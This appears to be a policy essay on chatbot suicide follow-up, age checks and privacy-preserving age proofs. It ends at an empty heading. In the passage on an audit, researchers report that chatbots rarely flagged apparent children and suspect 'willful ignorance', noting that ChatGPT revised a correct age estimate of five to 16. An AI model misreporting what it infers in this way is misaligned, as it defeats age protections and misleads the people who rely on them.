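Adults can choose whom ChatGPT may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on 7 May. The user nominates one adult in the settings, such as a friend or relative. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can nominate someone else.

Once the contact has accepted, software looks for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern. If it finds one, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to talk to the contact first, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or another channel.

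The message names the user, explains that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and encourages the contact to check in. It contains no transcript or details of the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

The warning is sensible because without it, users might fear that any dark remark could secretly reach their trusted contact. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that if the user receives no warning, no reviewer will see the conversation under this feature and the contact will hear nothing. The Californian trial of doctors' promises also suggests that being open about the limits of confidentiality preserves some trust. But a user who is determined to die could respond to the warning by removing the contact or stopping typing.

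Trusted Contact doesn't require a legal name, but it reveals more than an email address. OpenAI needs the contact's email address, and the invitation includes the user's name and email address. If a user with an anonymous-looking account nominates her husband, she gives OpenAI a good clue to who she is. OpenAI also gets information about her husband, who may never have used ChatGPT.

The feature leaves out many people who might need it. Users and their contacts must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. It doesn't work in some countries or in shared workspaces, such as those employers and universities provide. Logged-out users can't set it up because it has to be linked to an account. Most importantly, it can't help someone who has nobody to nominate, or whose only candidate is the person they fear.

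Neither OpenAI page reports how many people have chosen a contact, how many alerts the company has sent, or what happened afterwards. ED-SAFE is a rough guide to uptake. Its callers invited patients to involve a partner, relative or friend, but only 20% of patients had someone who took at least one call. Uptake could be lower for a feature that users must find in a settings menu.

OpenAI could test the feature without denying it to anyone. It could prompt a randomly chosen half of adult users to nominate a contact, then survey both halves several months later about suicide attempts and whether anyone had helped them. If many more people in the prompted half chose a contact, any difference in later attempts would show whether having one helped. Attempts are rare, so the survey would have to be very large or focus on users who had agreed to take part after an earlier crisis.

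### When follow-up is worth losing some users

If a service requires contact details from everyone so that it can offer follow-up, some people will leave, but those who stay may benefit from the follow-up. We can compare the two effects with a simple rule.

Let B be the average benefit that a user gets from the chatbot without identification. If the requirement drives away a share d of users, those who remain still get B, plus an average extra benefit E from follow-up. The total benefit per original user is then (1 − d)(B + E), compared with B before. Identification pays only if:

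**E/B > d/(1 − d)**

If 20% of users leave, the average benefit to those who stay must rise by more than 25%. If 5% leave, it must rise by just over 5%, and if half leave, it must double. The studies of deterrence don't give a reliable estimate of the share of users who leave, so a company should try several values.

E is an average over everyone who stays, including the great majority who never have a crisis. If 20% of the original users have left and follow-up reaches one in 100 of those who remain, the people it reaches must gain, on average, more than 25 times B. That could happen if B is mild comfort and follow-up sometimes prevents a death, but not if follow-up only makes people feel cared for.

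The calculation is different if the service asks only users who are already in crisis. Imagine 100 people who would make 20 suicide attempts without any help. Suppose the chatbot alone would prevent two attempts and follow-up would prevent another five. Requiring contact details then prevents more attempts than not requiring them, as long as fewer than 71% of the group leave. If follow-up prevents only one more attempt, the limit falls to 33%. If it prevents none, the requirement does harm if even one person leaves. The figure of two attempts is invented because nobody knows how many the chatbot would prevent, but the example shows how much the result depends on whether follow-up works.

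The rule assumes that B is positive. If the chatbot doesn't help its users, any benefit from follow-up justifies the requirement. If it harms them, requiring identification could benefit them by driving them away, even if follow-up did nothing. A company in that position should fix or withdraw the chatbot rather than ask for phone numbers.

It also assumes that those who leave get no help elsewhere. If they get half as much help from a friend or another service, the threshold at d = 20% falls from 25% to 12.5%. If they get more help than B, they benefit from leaving. But some may switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. If that harms each of them as much as the original chatbot would have helped, the threshold rises to 50%.

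Finally, the rule assumes that the people who leave would have benefited as much as the average user. They may well lose more by leaving, as someone hiding from an abusive partner would. If they would have benefited twice as much as average, the threshold at d = 20% would double from 25% to 50%. If they were mostly curious adults with little need for the chatbot, it would be below 25%.

A company can avoid most of this loss by making follow-up optional. Someone who refuses to give a phone number can then keep talking, so d includes only people who leave because they were asked. It is probably best to ask after the chatbot has responded to the crisis, and to say clearly who will call, when, and what they will do if nobody answers.

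## How accurate are age checks, and what do they cost users?

An age check must be mandatory to enforce an age limit, unlike crisis follow-up, which a company can let users decline. Companies have five main ways to find out a user's age, and the more reliable ones generally require users to reveal more about themselves.

| Method | What the user reveals | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | The chatbot company |
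| Age signal | An age or birth date, entered when setting up the device | The maker of the operating system, which passes an age range to the app |
| Age inference | Nothing extra, but the company analyses how the person uses the service | The chatbot company |
| Age estimation | An image of the face | Usually a contractor, or nobody if the phone does the analysis |
| Age verification | A document with a name, birth date and photo, often with a selfie to match | Usually a contractor |

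### Asking the user or the phone

Children often lie when a website asks how old they are. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over. Hardly any adults claim to be children, so nearly all the errors let minors through. Self-declaration therefore burdens adults very little, but it protects only the children who answer honestly.

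California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, moves the age question from the app to the device. From 1 January 2027, the operating system's provider must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a new device. Apps must request a signal that shows which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over. The developer doesn't learn the user's birth date or name.

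The Act doesn't require anyone to prove the age they enter. A signal should be much more accurate than a ticked box when a parent sets up a child's phone, but no better when a 14-year-old sets up her own. It will also be wrong when a child borrows a parent's tablet. Nobody can measure how common these errors are until the system is running.

If a developer's own information clearly and convincingly shows that the signal is wrong, the developer must give that information priority. Most apps will rarely have such information, but a chatbot may receive it whenever a child mentions her age.

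### Working out age from conversations

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested what chatbots do with that information. They wrote messages as imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, including spelling mistakes, and sent them to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity without logging in. After each message, they asked the chatbot to guess the user's age and counted any guess under 13 as correct.

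The chatbots guessed correctly 93% of the time when a chat contained one message stating the child's age, birthday or school year, and 99% of the time in longer chats. When messages contained only indirect clues, such as a favourite cartoon or a maths problem, the chatbots were right 19% of the time after one message and 42% after six. After one such message, they were right half the time for the five-year-olds, whose spelling was a strong clue, but only 3% of the time for the 11-year-olds.

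None of the chatbots blocked the user in any of the 720 chats with an imaginary child, and they suggested involving an adult in only two. All five companies barred under-13s, although Google made an exception for parent-supervised accounts.

Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance", partly because the chatbots guessed the ages of teenagers and adults more readily. A more innocent explanation is that most users are adults, so a chatbot with little evidence will be right more often if it guesses an adult age. But that doesn't explain why, in one chat, ChatGPT correctly calculated from a birthday that the user was five, then changed its answer to 16.

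The researchers also built a test chatbot instructed to end the conversation once it was confident the user was under 13. It did so in 59 of 60 chats in which the child gave direct information about their age, so companies could easily do more. But a child who gets blocked for mentioning her age can start a new logged-out chat and not mention it.

The audit used scripted child personas and logged-out chats, so it can't show how accurately a company could judge age from months of account activity, as OpenAI tries to do.

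### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT accounts in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the software bases its prediction on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the service over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. Android Authority reported that ChatGPT uses its under-18 settings when the prediction is uncertain.

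An adult whom the software classes as a minor keeps the account but gets the teenage version of ChatGPT. This version limits sexual, romantic and violent role-play, graphic violence and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. To get the adult version back, the user gives Persona, an identity-checking company, a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate, but not the images.

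Adults can avoid the check by staying in the teenage version. However, the prediction can change, so someone who has used the adult version for a year may have to prove their age to keep it. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once its contractor, Persona, has verified it. People who don't want software to analyze their habits may therefore have to show Persona their face or passport to stop it.

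Neither of OpenAI's explanations gives an error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the software had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. That figure doesn't show how many adults it wrongly restricted. Adults who keep students' hours or often discuss school, such as undergraduates and teachers, are probably most at risk of being wrongly restricted, judging by the software's inputs.

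Both kinds of mistake matter, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors but misjudges 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people flagged would be adults, who would then have to prove their age or accept restrictions.

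If only 3% of users were minors, the same software would flag 27,000 minors and 48,500 adults, so nearly two-thirds of those flagged would be adults. Software could therefore be useful on a companion app popular with teenagers but mostly inconvenience adults on a tax-advice chatbot. The number of adults wrongly flagged also grows with the size of the service. If 10% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were minors and all its users had accounts, a 5% error rate would restrict 54 million adults.

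### Estimating age from a face

Facial estimation software learns from photographs of people whose ages are known, then estimates a new person's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. It doesn't need a name, and it can delete the photo immediately. But a 17-year-old can look the same as an 18-year-old, so services often require an estimated age well above the legal age. Under a rule called Challenge 25, anyone the software estimates to be at least 25 gets in, and everyone else must prove their age another way.

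The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, tests this software on millions of official photographs. It published *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) and has since updated the report with results up to August 2025. The report found that the share of 17-year-olds who passed under Challenge 25 ranged from about 2% with the best software to 52% with the worst. The best products sent about 13% of adults to a second check.

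The 13% figure assumes that equal numbers of people of every age from 18 to 71 use the service. Chatbot users are younger than this assumes, and the software is much less likely to pass young adults. One of the most accurate programs, from the company Regula, passed only 4% of 18-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds. The rest would have needed another proof of age, most likely a document.

If the ages of the 45,000 adults in the illustration were evenly spread, about 5,700 of them would still need another proof of age under Challenge 25 with Regula's program. If they were all aged 18 to 20, about 41,000 would. The actual number would probably be closer to the second figure, because the adults whom software mistakes for minors are likely to be mostly young.

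A stricter age check stops more minors but also sends more adults to a second check. When NIST raised the pass mark for Regula's program from 25 to 28, the share of 17-year-olds who passed fell from 2.4% to 0.5%, while the share of adults who needed a second check rose from 12.6% to 19%.

NIST published newer results in May 2026. Software from the German company Dermalog let through the smallest share of underage people under Challenge 25, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article doesn't specify which ages this figure covers, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier results for 17-year-olds. The article also reports that average errors and the gaps between demographic groups are shrinking in the newest software.

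Those gaps were large in the 2025 results. With Regula's program, about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa passed as 25 or older, compared with 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe and 0.3% of boys born in East Africa. According to slides by Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, the average error ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity.

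Most of the programs let through a larger share of underage girls than boys, so girls are more likely to lose protections meant for children. Men may be more likely to face an unnecessary second check. In the May 2026 results, Entrust's software wrongly turned back 12.8% of men and 6% of women.

The NIST figures may also be better than a chatbot company would achieve. Many of the photographs came from visa and immigration offices, where staff control the lighting and pose. One program from the British company Yoti had an average error of 3.3 years for people aged 18 to 24, which rose to 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at border crossings. NIST also did not test deliberate deception. In July 2025, British users got past Discord's face scan by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

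### Australia's trial

Australia's government commissioned a trial of age checks before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers and showed that age checks were practical and achievable, according to the government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*.

That conclusion seems too generous given the results for facial estimation. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) combined tests on school students with tests on volunteers posing as customers. When set to accept anyone it estimated to be 16 or older, the software let through 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13. It also turned away 13.9% of 16-year-olds. These averages exclude two suppliers whose software performed consistently badly.

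The Australian results look much worse than NIST's mainly because the pass mark left no margin for error. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the trial, said that expecting facial estimation to enforce an exact age without such a margin was a "fundamental misunderstanding". It suggested that services for people aged 16 and over admit only users the software judges to be at least 19. Many 16- and 17-year-olds would then need another way to prove their age, and they are less likely than adults to have an official document.

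Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, took part in the trial. Its average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across groups of participants, and its accuracy varied more for children under 13. These results don't show how Persona performs for ChatGPT, because the error rates also depend on the pass mark OpenAI uses.

The trial's treatment of race drew criticism. Average errors were 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for people with the darkest. The scheme considered this gap acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment law. But The Guardian analysed the raw data and found that the software was less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Tony Allen, the trial's director, replied that the report had not covered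 everything the data could show. The scheme had acknowledged that some of its samples were too small to compare groups properly.

A difference in average error between groups can also understate the problem for people close to an age limit. The software's estimate matters to a 15-year-old because it puts her above or below 16. The trial should have compared how often the software put people in each group on the wrong side of the limit.

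### Checking a document

An identity document gives an exact age if it is genuine and belongs to the user. The contractor reads the birth date and usually compares the photo with a live selfie, which makes it harder for a teenager to use an older brother's licence. A good forgery, or the licence of a sibling who looks very similar, might still pass.

This method also reveals the most about the user. OpenAI tells users that the document must clearly show their full name, birth date and photo, though they may cover its number. Persona therefore sees the user's name, but OpenAI doesn't receive the document. Some cryptographic methods could avoid this by letting people prove their age without showing the rest of the document.

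Document checks fail mainly for adults who don't have the right papers. Jillian Andres Rothschild and colleagues at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million adult US citizens had no current driving licence. The share was 18% among Black citizens and 5% among white citizens. Persona accepts other documents, including passports and residency permits, which will help some of these people.

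Young adults can fail an age check at several stages. A 19-year-old may be taken for a minor because she writes like a student, fail a face scan because she looks under 25, and have no passport or driving licence to correct the mistake. If the service requires an adult account, she loses access. On ChatGPT she would keep the teenage version, which should still be able to discuss abuse or suicidal thoughts with her.

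### When identity data leaks

In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer-service system run by a contractor. The attackers may have seen about 70,000 users' government ID photos. Many of them had sent their documents to appeal against an age decision, so some were probably adults whom Discord had wrongly classed as minors. Another breach, reported in September 2026, involved scans of driving licences.

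The Discord case shows a weakness in promises to delete identity data. A company can delete every image from its age-check system and still have copies in support emails, because people the system rejects will ask staff for help. The number of documents at risk therefore depends partly on how often the age check is wrong. In the illustration, a 5% error rate gives 45,000 adults a reason to send an identity document, compared with 9,000 at a 1% error rate.

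Women faced a similar danger on Tea, an app for sharing warnings about men they had dated. Tea asked new users for a selfie, and at one time an ID photo, to show that they were women. In July 2025, it disclosed that intruders had obtained about 13,000 of these images from an old storage system, although it had told users that it would delete them. A second leak exposed private messages, some about abortions and cheating partners.

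Tea's users had identified themselves to make the service safer, and the checks left them exposed when Tea failed to protect the images. A chatbot company can reduce this risk by having a contractor do the check and report only an age range. An intruder would then have to break into two companies to match a passport with a conversation. This protects users less if the contractor also sends a full birth date, which can help identify someone when combined with other details in the chats.

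A face scan that runs entirely on the user's phone avoids most of these dangers, since no image leaves the device. Two suppliers in the Australian trial offered this. People who failed the scan would need another method, and the company would have to protect whatever they sent.

### Where people go instead

Age checks can push people towards services that don't have them. The best evidence concerns pornography. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states that required age checks with searches in similar states that didn't. Searches for Pornhub, which mostly blocked users in those states instead of checking their ages, fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that ignored the laws rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state or country, rose by 24%.

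These percentages don't show how many people switched. The sites started with different numbers of searches, so a 48% rise for one may not offset a 51% fall for the other. The researchers also couldn't tell adults from minors. If most of those who switched were adults avoiding an ID check, the laws might still have kept many children away.

A similar pattern followed in Britain when its age checks for pornography took effect on 25 July 2025. Visits to Pornhub fell by 47% in about two weeks, according to the analytics company Similarweb. Ofcom estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the change to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Some of the missing visitors were probably still using Pornhub through a VPN, which makes their visits appear to come from another country.

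Chatbot users might behave differently. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT for a year may be willing to take a selfie to keep a familiar service and perhaps its memory of earlier conversations. A new user has much less to lose. Users can also easily switch to small companion apps that don't check age, or run a downloaded model on their own computer.

Moving to another service could be dangerous if it has weaker safeguards. Small apps often rely on APIs, and Cantor and colleagues found that chatbots were much more likely to answer dangerous questions about suicide directly when accessed that way. An age check that sends a suicidal teenager from ChatGPT to such an app could therefore leave her worse off, even though it would lower the recorded number of minors among ChatGPT's adult users.

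Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s gives researchers a first chance to study how teenagers respond to such restrictions. Researchers could use data from a panel of consenting families to see whether teenagers who had used Character.AI moved to other companion apps, used general chatbots more, or spent less time with chatbots overall. They would need a comparison group of similar teenagers who had never used it, because chatbot use was growing anyway.

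New York's law will provide a better test of age checks from January 2027. Researchers could track VPN use and visits to checked and unchecked chatbots in New York and similar states. If use of checked services fell only in New York while use of unchecked services rose by a similar number of hours, this would suggest that users were switching to unchecked chatbots, as they did with pornography sites. If total use fell among minors but hardly changed among adults, the checks would be working much as their supporters hope.

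Total hours would still not show whether a small group had left for fear of being identified while everyone else accepted the checks, and that group matters most here. The panel should therefore include an anonymous survey asking people in both states whether they had recently wanted to discuss abuse, drugs or suicidal thoughts with a chatbot, and where they went if an age check stopped them.

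## Can people prove their age without revealing who they are?

A document check shows a contractor the user's name, face and birth date, although the chatbot company needs to know only whether she is at least 18. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been developing ways to prove one fact from a document while keeping the rest private. A phone can now do this in about a second, but the systems governments are introducing don't always use the methods that protect people best.

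### Digital wristbands

The process starts with an issuer, an organisation that already knows the person, such as the office that grants driving licences. The issuer signs a statement about her with a digital signature, a code that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check. She keeps the signed statement on her phone and shows it to services that trust the issuer. If she can do so without revealing who she is, the statement is called an anonymous credential.

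In *Anonymous credentials*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) traces the idea to David Chaum and compares it to a wristband at a club. Someone at the door checks each guest's ID and hands out an unmarked wristband, and the bartender serves anyone wearing one.

Unlike real wristbands, digital ones are easy to copy. If all adults shared the same code, one of them could post it online for 13-year-olds to use. But services could track adults if each had a different code.

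Chaum's answer was the blind signature. The user's phone picks a long random number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised version. The phone then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. Services accept each number only once, so copies are of little use.

Apple, Google and Cloudflare already use a version of this called Privacy Pass, which lets people skip some of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But each Privacy Pass token works once and carries a single fact, so anyone who used tokens to prove their age would have to keep going back to the issuer for new ones. Green warns that if a phone fetches a token just as it opens a website, the issuer and the website might be able to identify the user by comparing times.

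### One visit to a chatbot

A zero-knowledge proof avoids these return trips. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth.

A simple game shows how someone can prove one fact without revealing another. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would guess correctly half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. A phone's proof of age also makes successful cheating extremely unlikely, but it takes one message instead of many rounds.

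Here is how an 18-year-old could use such a proof to open a chatbot on 5 December 2026:

1. Some months earlier, the licensing office checked her identity and signed a digital licence containing her name, address and birth date. The licence also contains a public key. The matching private key stays in a secure chip in her phone, which can sign messages with the key but should never reveal it.
2. The chatbot company asks for proof that she is an adult and sends a challenge, a random number that it will not use again.
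3. She unlocks her phone and approves the request. The chip signs the challenge, and the phone computes a proof that she holds a valid licence showing she is old enough.
4. The company checks the proof with a program that either accepts or rejects it.

More exactly, the phone proves that it knows a licence L, the office's signature s and the chip's signature t, such that:

**s is valid for L, the birth date in L is 5 December 2008 or earlier, and t is valid for the challenge under the key in L**

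The company supplies the cutoff date and the challenge, and it knows the licensing office's public key. It never receives L, s or t. Because the challenge is new each time, someone who intercepts the proof cannot use it for another visit.

| Fact | Licensing office alone | Chatbot company alone | Both, comparing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her name and birth date | Knows | Doesn't know | Know, from the office's files |
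| An adult opened the chatbot at 11 p.m. | Doesn't know | Knows | Know |
| She was that adult | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Can't tell from the proof |

The bottom row depends on unlinkability, which means that no one can tell whether two uses of a credential came from the same person. The strongest form holds even if the issuer and the service share all their data. This matters for sensitive conversations because the issuer is often a government, which may also be able to order a chatbot company to hand over its records.

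### The designs in use

| Design | Position in late 2026 | Could issuer and service identify the user together? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile driving licence that discloses selected facts | Several US states issue them | Yes |
| EU app with single-use credentials | Ready for countries to adopt | Yes |
| EU app with zero-knowledge proofs | Optional; in April, ready on Android but not on iPhones | Not from the proof |
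| French double anonymity | Pornography sites must offer it | Depends on the product |
| Google's zero-knowledge system | Google has published the code and is adding the system to its wallet | Not from the proof |

Mobile driving licences use a simpler method called selective disclosure. Educated Guesswork's *Using Government IDs for Age Assurance* explains that the issuer signs a list of scrambled codes, one for each fact about the holder. There are only about 40,000 plausible birth dates, so a service could scramble them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the issuer mixes a secret random number into each code. The phone can reveal a single entry, such as "18 or over: yes", along with its random number, and the service checks that the two produce the code on the signed list.

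The service learns nothing else from the licence, but the signed list is the same every time, so a chatbot company and an airline could compare lists and find the user's name. Apple reduces this risk by fetching a batch of licences with different codes and using a new one each time. But the issuer made them all, so it could still recognise them if the chatbot company handed them over. The licences may also have few uses so far. Green had one on an iPhone in March 2026 but couldn't "really do anything with it".

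The EU's age-verification app, a template that each member state can adapt, has a similar weakness. The European Commission announced that the app was ready on 15 April 2026, and its *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) asked member states to make it available by the end of the year. According to the Commission's technical site, *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, services learn only whether a user meets the age threshold, and nobody can use the system to link visits to different services.

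The EU's age-verification specification does not guarantee that users stay anonymous. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, published by the digital-rights network EDRi, points out that the specification recommends that apps use zero-knowledge proofs ("should") but requires issuers to support batches of single-use credentials ("shall"). Two websites can't match a user's single-use credentials, but each credential contains codes and keys that the issuer can trace to a person, so a website and the issuer can identify the user by working together.

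The protection may depend on the user's phone. In April, zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android but still unfinished on iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*. iPhone users would get batches instead, and would have to verify their age again when those ran out.

King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026) reported that researchers found vulnerabilities in the app within hours of its release. EDRi calls the flaws serious but basic, and worries more about the design. Governments can fix the flaws in a demonstration app before they release their own versions, but the fixes won't help if those versions leave out the zero-knowledge proofs.

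Even those proofs are not enough to protect anonymity if the software that handles them reports to the issuer. The Commission recommends that the issuer also supply the app, and its specification does not forbid the issuer from keeping records. EDRi says that some of the code in Denmark's app is secret, including the part that runs on the phone, and that several governments don't plan to follow the Commission's specification. The EU's promise will therefore have to be checked in each country.

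In a talk to cryptographers, *Age verification and privacy. An impossible equation?*, Blazy (2024) asked whether age verifiers should be able to see who is looking at what. France's answer is double anonymity, under which the company that checks a user's age does not learn which site she is visiting, and the site does not learn who she is. Since April 2025, the French media regulator has required pornography sites to offer at least one method of this kind.

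Even if the site doesn't know who a user is and the age checker doesn't know which site she is visiting, the two companies can sometimes identify her by sharing records. In a simple version, the site gives the user a random number, which she takes to the age checker to sign. The checker doesn't know where the number came from, but both companies have seen it and could use it to match their records. A blind signature would prevent this match, so users' privacy depends on which method a product uses.

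Google's system hides the signature altogether. It is based on Longfellow, a method from Frigo and shelat's *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024). ECDSA is a type of signature that many official digital documents already carry. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, from the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), explains that these signatures were a major obstacle because older zero-knowledge systems handled them badly and government bodies had not approved the signatures that would have worked better. Replacing every licence and passport would have taken years.

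Longfellow works with existing documents. According to eid-privacy's *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, a summary of the research, Longfellow takes 60 milliseconds to prove that one signature is valid and 1.2 seconds to produce a full proof from a mobile ID on a phone. It also needs no trusted setup, a preparatory step in some other systems that could let a dishonest organiser forge proofs.

Google named the dating app Bumble as an early partner. It also published its zero-knowledge proof code and, in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, offered it to EU countries for their own wallets. In June 2026, *Google Wallet ID passes will be available in select EU states this summer* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Google was also introducing an age check with a European bank. A bank could help customers who have no digital licence, since it has usually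 already checked their ages.

Educated Guesswork found in 2025 that Google had not published a complete protocol or explained how it would limit credential sharing. Green wrote in April 2026 that Google was still standardising the system. Programmers have also made serious mistakes in other zero-knowledge systems, although most of those mistakes let people prove false statements and did not expose anyone's data.

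ChatGPT users get less protection than these designs offer, because Persona sends OpenAI their birth date or an age estimate. Persona has published a "double-blind" design in which a service opens a session anonymously and receives an encrypted answer such as "over 18". With this design, OpenAI would have one less clue to a user's identity, though Persona would presumably still see the user's face or ID document.

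### A separate pseudonym for every service

An unlinkable proof creates a problem for a service that wants to ban someone, because the person can come back and look like a new user. A service-specific pseudonym solves this. The credential contains a long secret number, and the phone computes a tag from it:

**tag = F(secret, name of the service)**

The function F is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The tag is the same each time the user visits one chatbot but different everywhere else, so two companies can't match their users by comparing tags. The phone also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the tag from the secret in a signed credential, so the user can't invent a new tag.

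The company can allow one account per tag and block the tag if it bans the user, without needing the user's name. OpenAI missed the second account that the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened after her ban, but a tag would have linked the two accounts immediately if she had used the same credential.

The secret is difficult to manage. If it were the user's licence number, the licensing office could calculate everyone's tag for every chatbot and identify each user. The issuer therefore shouldn't know the secret, and Green says that in practice the issuer and the user's phone often choose it jointly. But someone who can get a new secret by reporting a lost phone can also escape a ban. Someone with both a passport and a driving licence might have two secrets, and so be able to open two accounts. A strict limit of one account per person would require the issuers to coordinate.

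A permanent tag also connects all of a user's conversations with one company, as an account does. Green describes a way to ban people without this drawback. The service sends a new random number at each visit, and the phone computes the tag from that number instead of the service's name, so ordinary visits have unrelated tags. If a visitor breaks the rules, the service adds that visit's number and tag to a list, and everyone who arrives later must prove that their secret would not have produced the same tag from that number. With 1,000 bans, every proof must cover about 1,000 extra statements, so the method suits services that ban few people.

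Tags can also limit how many people share a credential. If the phone includes the date and a counter from 1 to 5 in the calculation, the user gets five different tags a day. A sixth visit would have to reuse a tag, so the service can refuse it. The service can't connect today's visits with each other or with yesterday's. Without the counter, the tag would stay the same all day and change at midnight, so the service could recognize a user that day even after they cleared their cookies. This could help enforce California's two-hour daily limit for children, but only if children had credentials too.

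### What a proof of age can't do

In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification*, Bellovin (2025) considers the technology fairly straightforward but the legal, economic and social obstacles formidable, and possibly insurmountable in some countries.

Many people have no ID to load into a wallet. About 7 million American citizens of voting age have no unexpired government photo ID, and roughly 850 million people worldwide have no ID at all, according to Arroyo. The EU app also excludes people who don't have a suitable smartphone or refuse facial recognition. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, recommends letting users choose among several methods, but found that many of the most private designs are not widely available. An undocumented immigrant without accepted ID may therefore have to choose between a face scan and the children's version of the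 chatbot.

People can also borrow a credential. A 15-year-old may know how to unlock her mother's phone, or her older brother may load his licence onto her phone. Educated Guesswork considers lending a phone practically impossible to detect. It would be more serious if someone extracted the private key from a phone and sold proofs to thousands of teenagers. Cheap phones often have weak security chips, and Green warns that a failure in any one of them could undermine the whole system. Unlinkability makes this fraud harder to notice, because the service can't see that all the proofs come from the same licence.

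Limits on tags help here by raising the price of sharing a key. Educated Guesswork gives an invented example in which breaking into a phone costs $500 and each key works for only five people. The seller would have to charge each person $100 to break even, which would put off most teenagers.

Relying on secure chips also gives phone makers a great deal of power. Issuers have to decide which companies' chips to trust, and most people's phones run software from Apple or Google. The developers of the EU app planned to have those two companies confirm that each phone and app was genuine. In an online discussion of the specification, *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* urged the developers to abandon the plan. The plan could lock out people who have removed Google's software from their phones for privacy reasons.

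A proof of age that withholds the user's name may not keep her anonymous, because her IP address, payment card or email address may already identify her to the chatbot company. EU law also requires identity wallets to keep a log that shows the user which services she has dealt with, so a violent husband who can unlock her phone might see that she opened a chatbot.

A proof of age also doesn't help in an emergency, because the company can't use it to find or contact the user.

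### Would easier proofs lead to more checks?

Many critics worry most that age checks will spread if the technology works. A check can now cost a company about 65 cents, according to Arroyo, or $650,000 for a million users. It also drives some users away, so companies have two reasons not to check ages unless the law requires it. If a check were free and took one tap, recipe sites and news sites might start asking for one too. Educated Guesswork compares this to induced demand, the tendency of new roads to attract more traffic.

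Governments could also change what information the system collects. EDRi reports that Belgium is considering making people give their legal identity before they use social media, and that Austria is considering the same for video platforms. An app that proves age from an official document could probably be adapted to send a name as well. Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) reports that the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would extend age checks to AI services, games and app stores, with identity wallets as the long-term method. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported that digital-rights groups were still warning that month that the wallets' safeguards were not ready.

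Supporters can reply that the checks are coming anyway. Educated Guesswork argues that the right comparison is with today's face scans and photographed documents, which don't hide the user's identity from the company doing the check. This reply is convincing where a law requires age checks, as New York's will from January, because refusing to build a private method there would leave people with less private ones.

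It is much less convincing where lawmakers have not yet decided whether to require checks, because they may vote for checks believing that the privacy problem is solved. Techdirt's *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, a reprint of an EFF article, criticises supporters for treating the technology as if it solved that problem. EFF also wants rules on which services may ask for proof of age, with penalties for breaking them. Such rules would address much of the fear that age checks will spread. A chatbot company could ask for a user's age only when the law required it or the user wanted something restricted to adults, and a wallet could reject any request for a name.

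### Testing the promise

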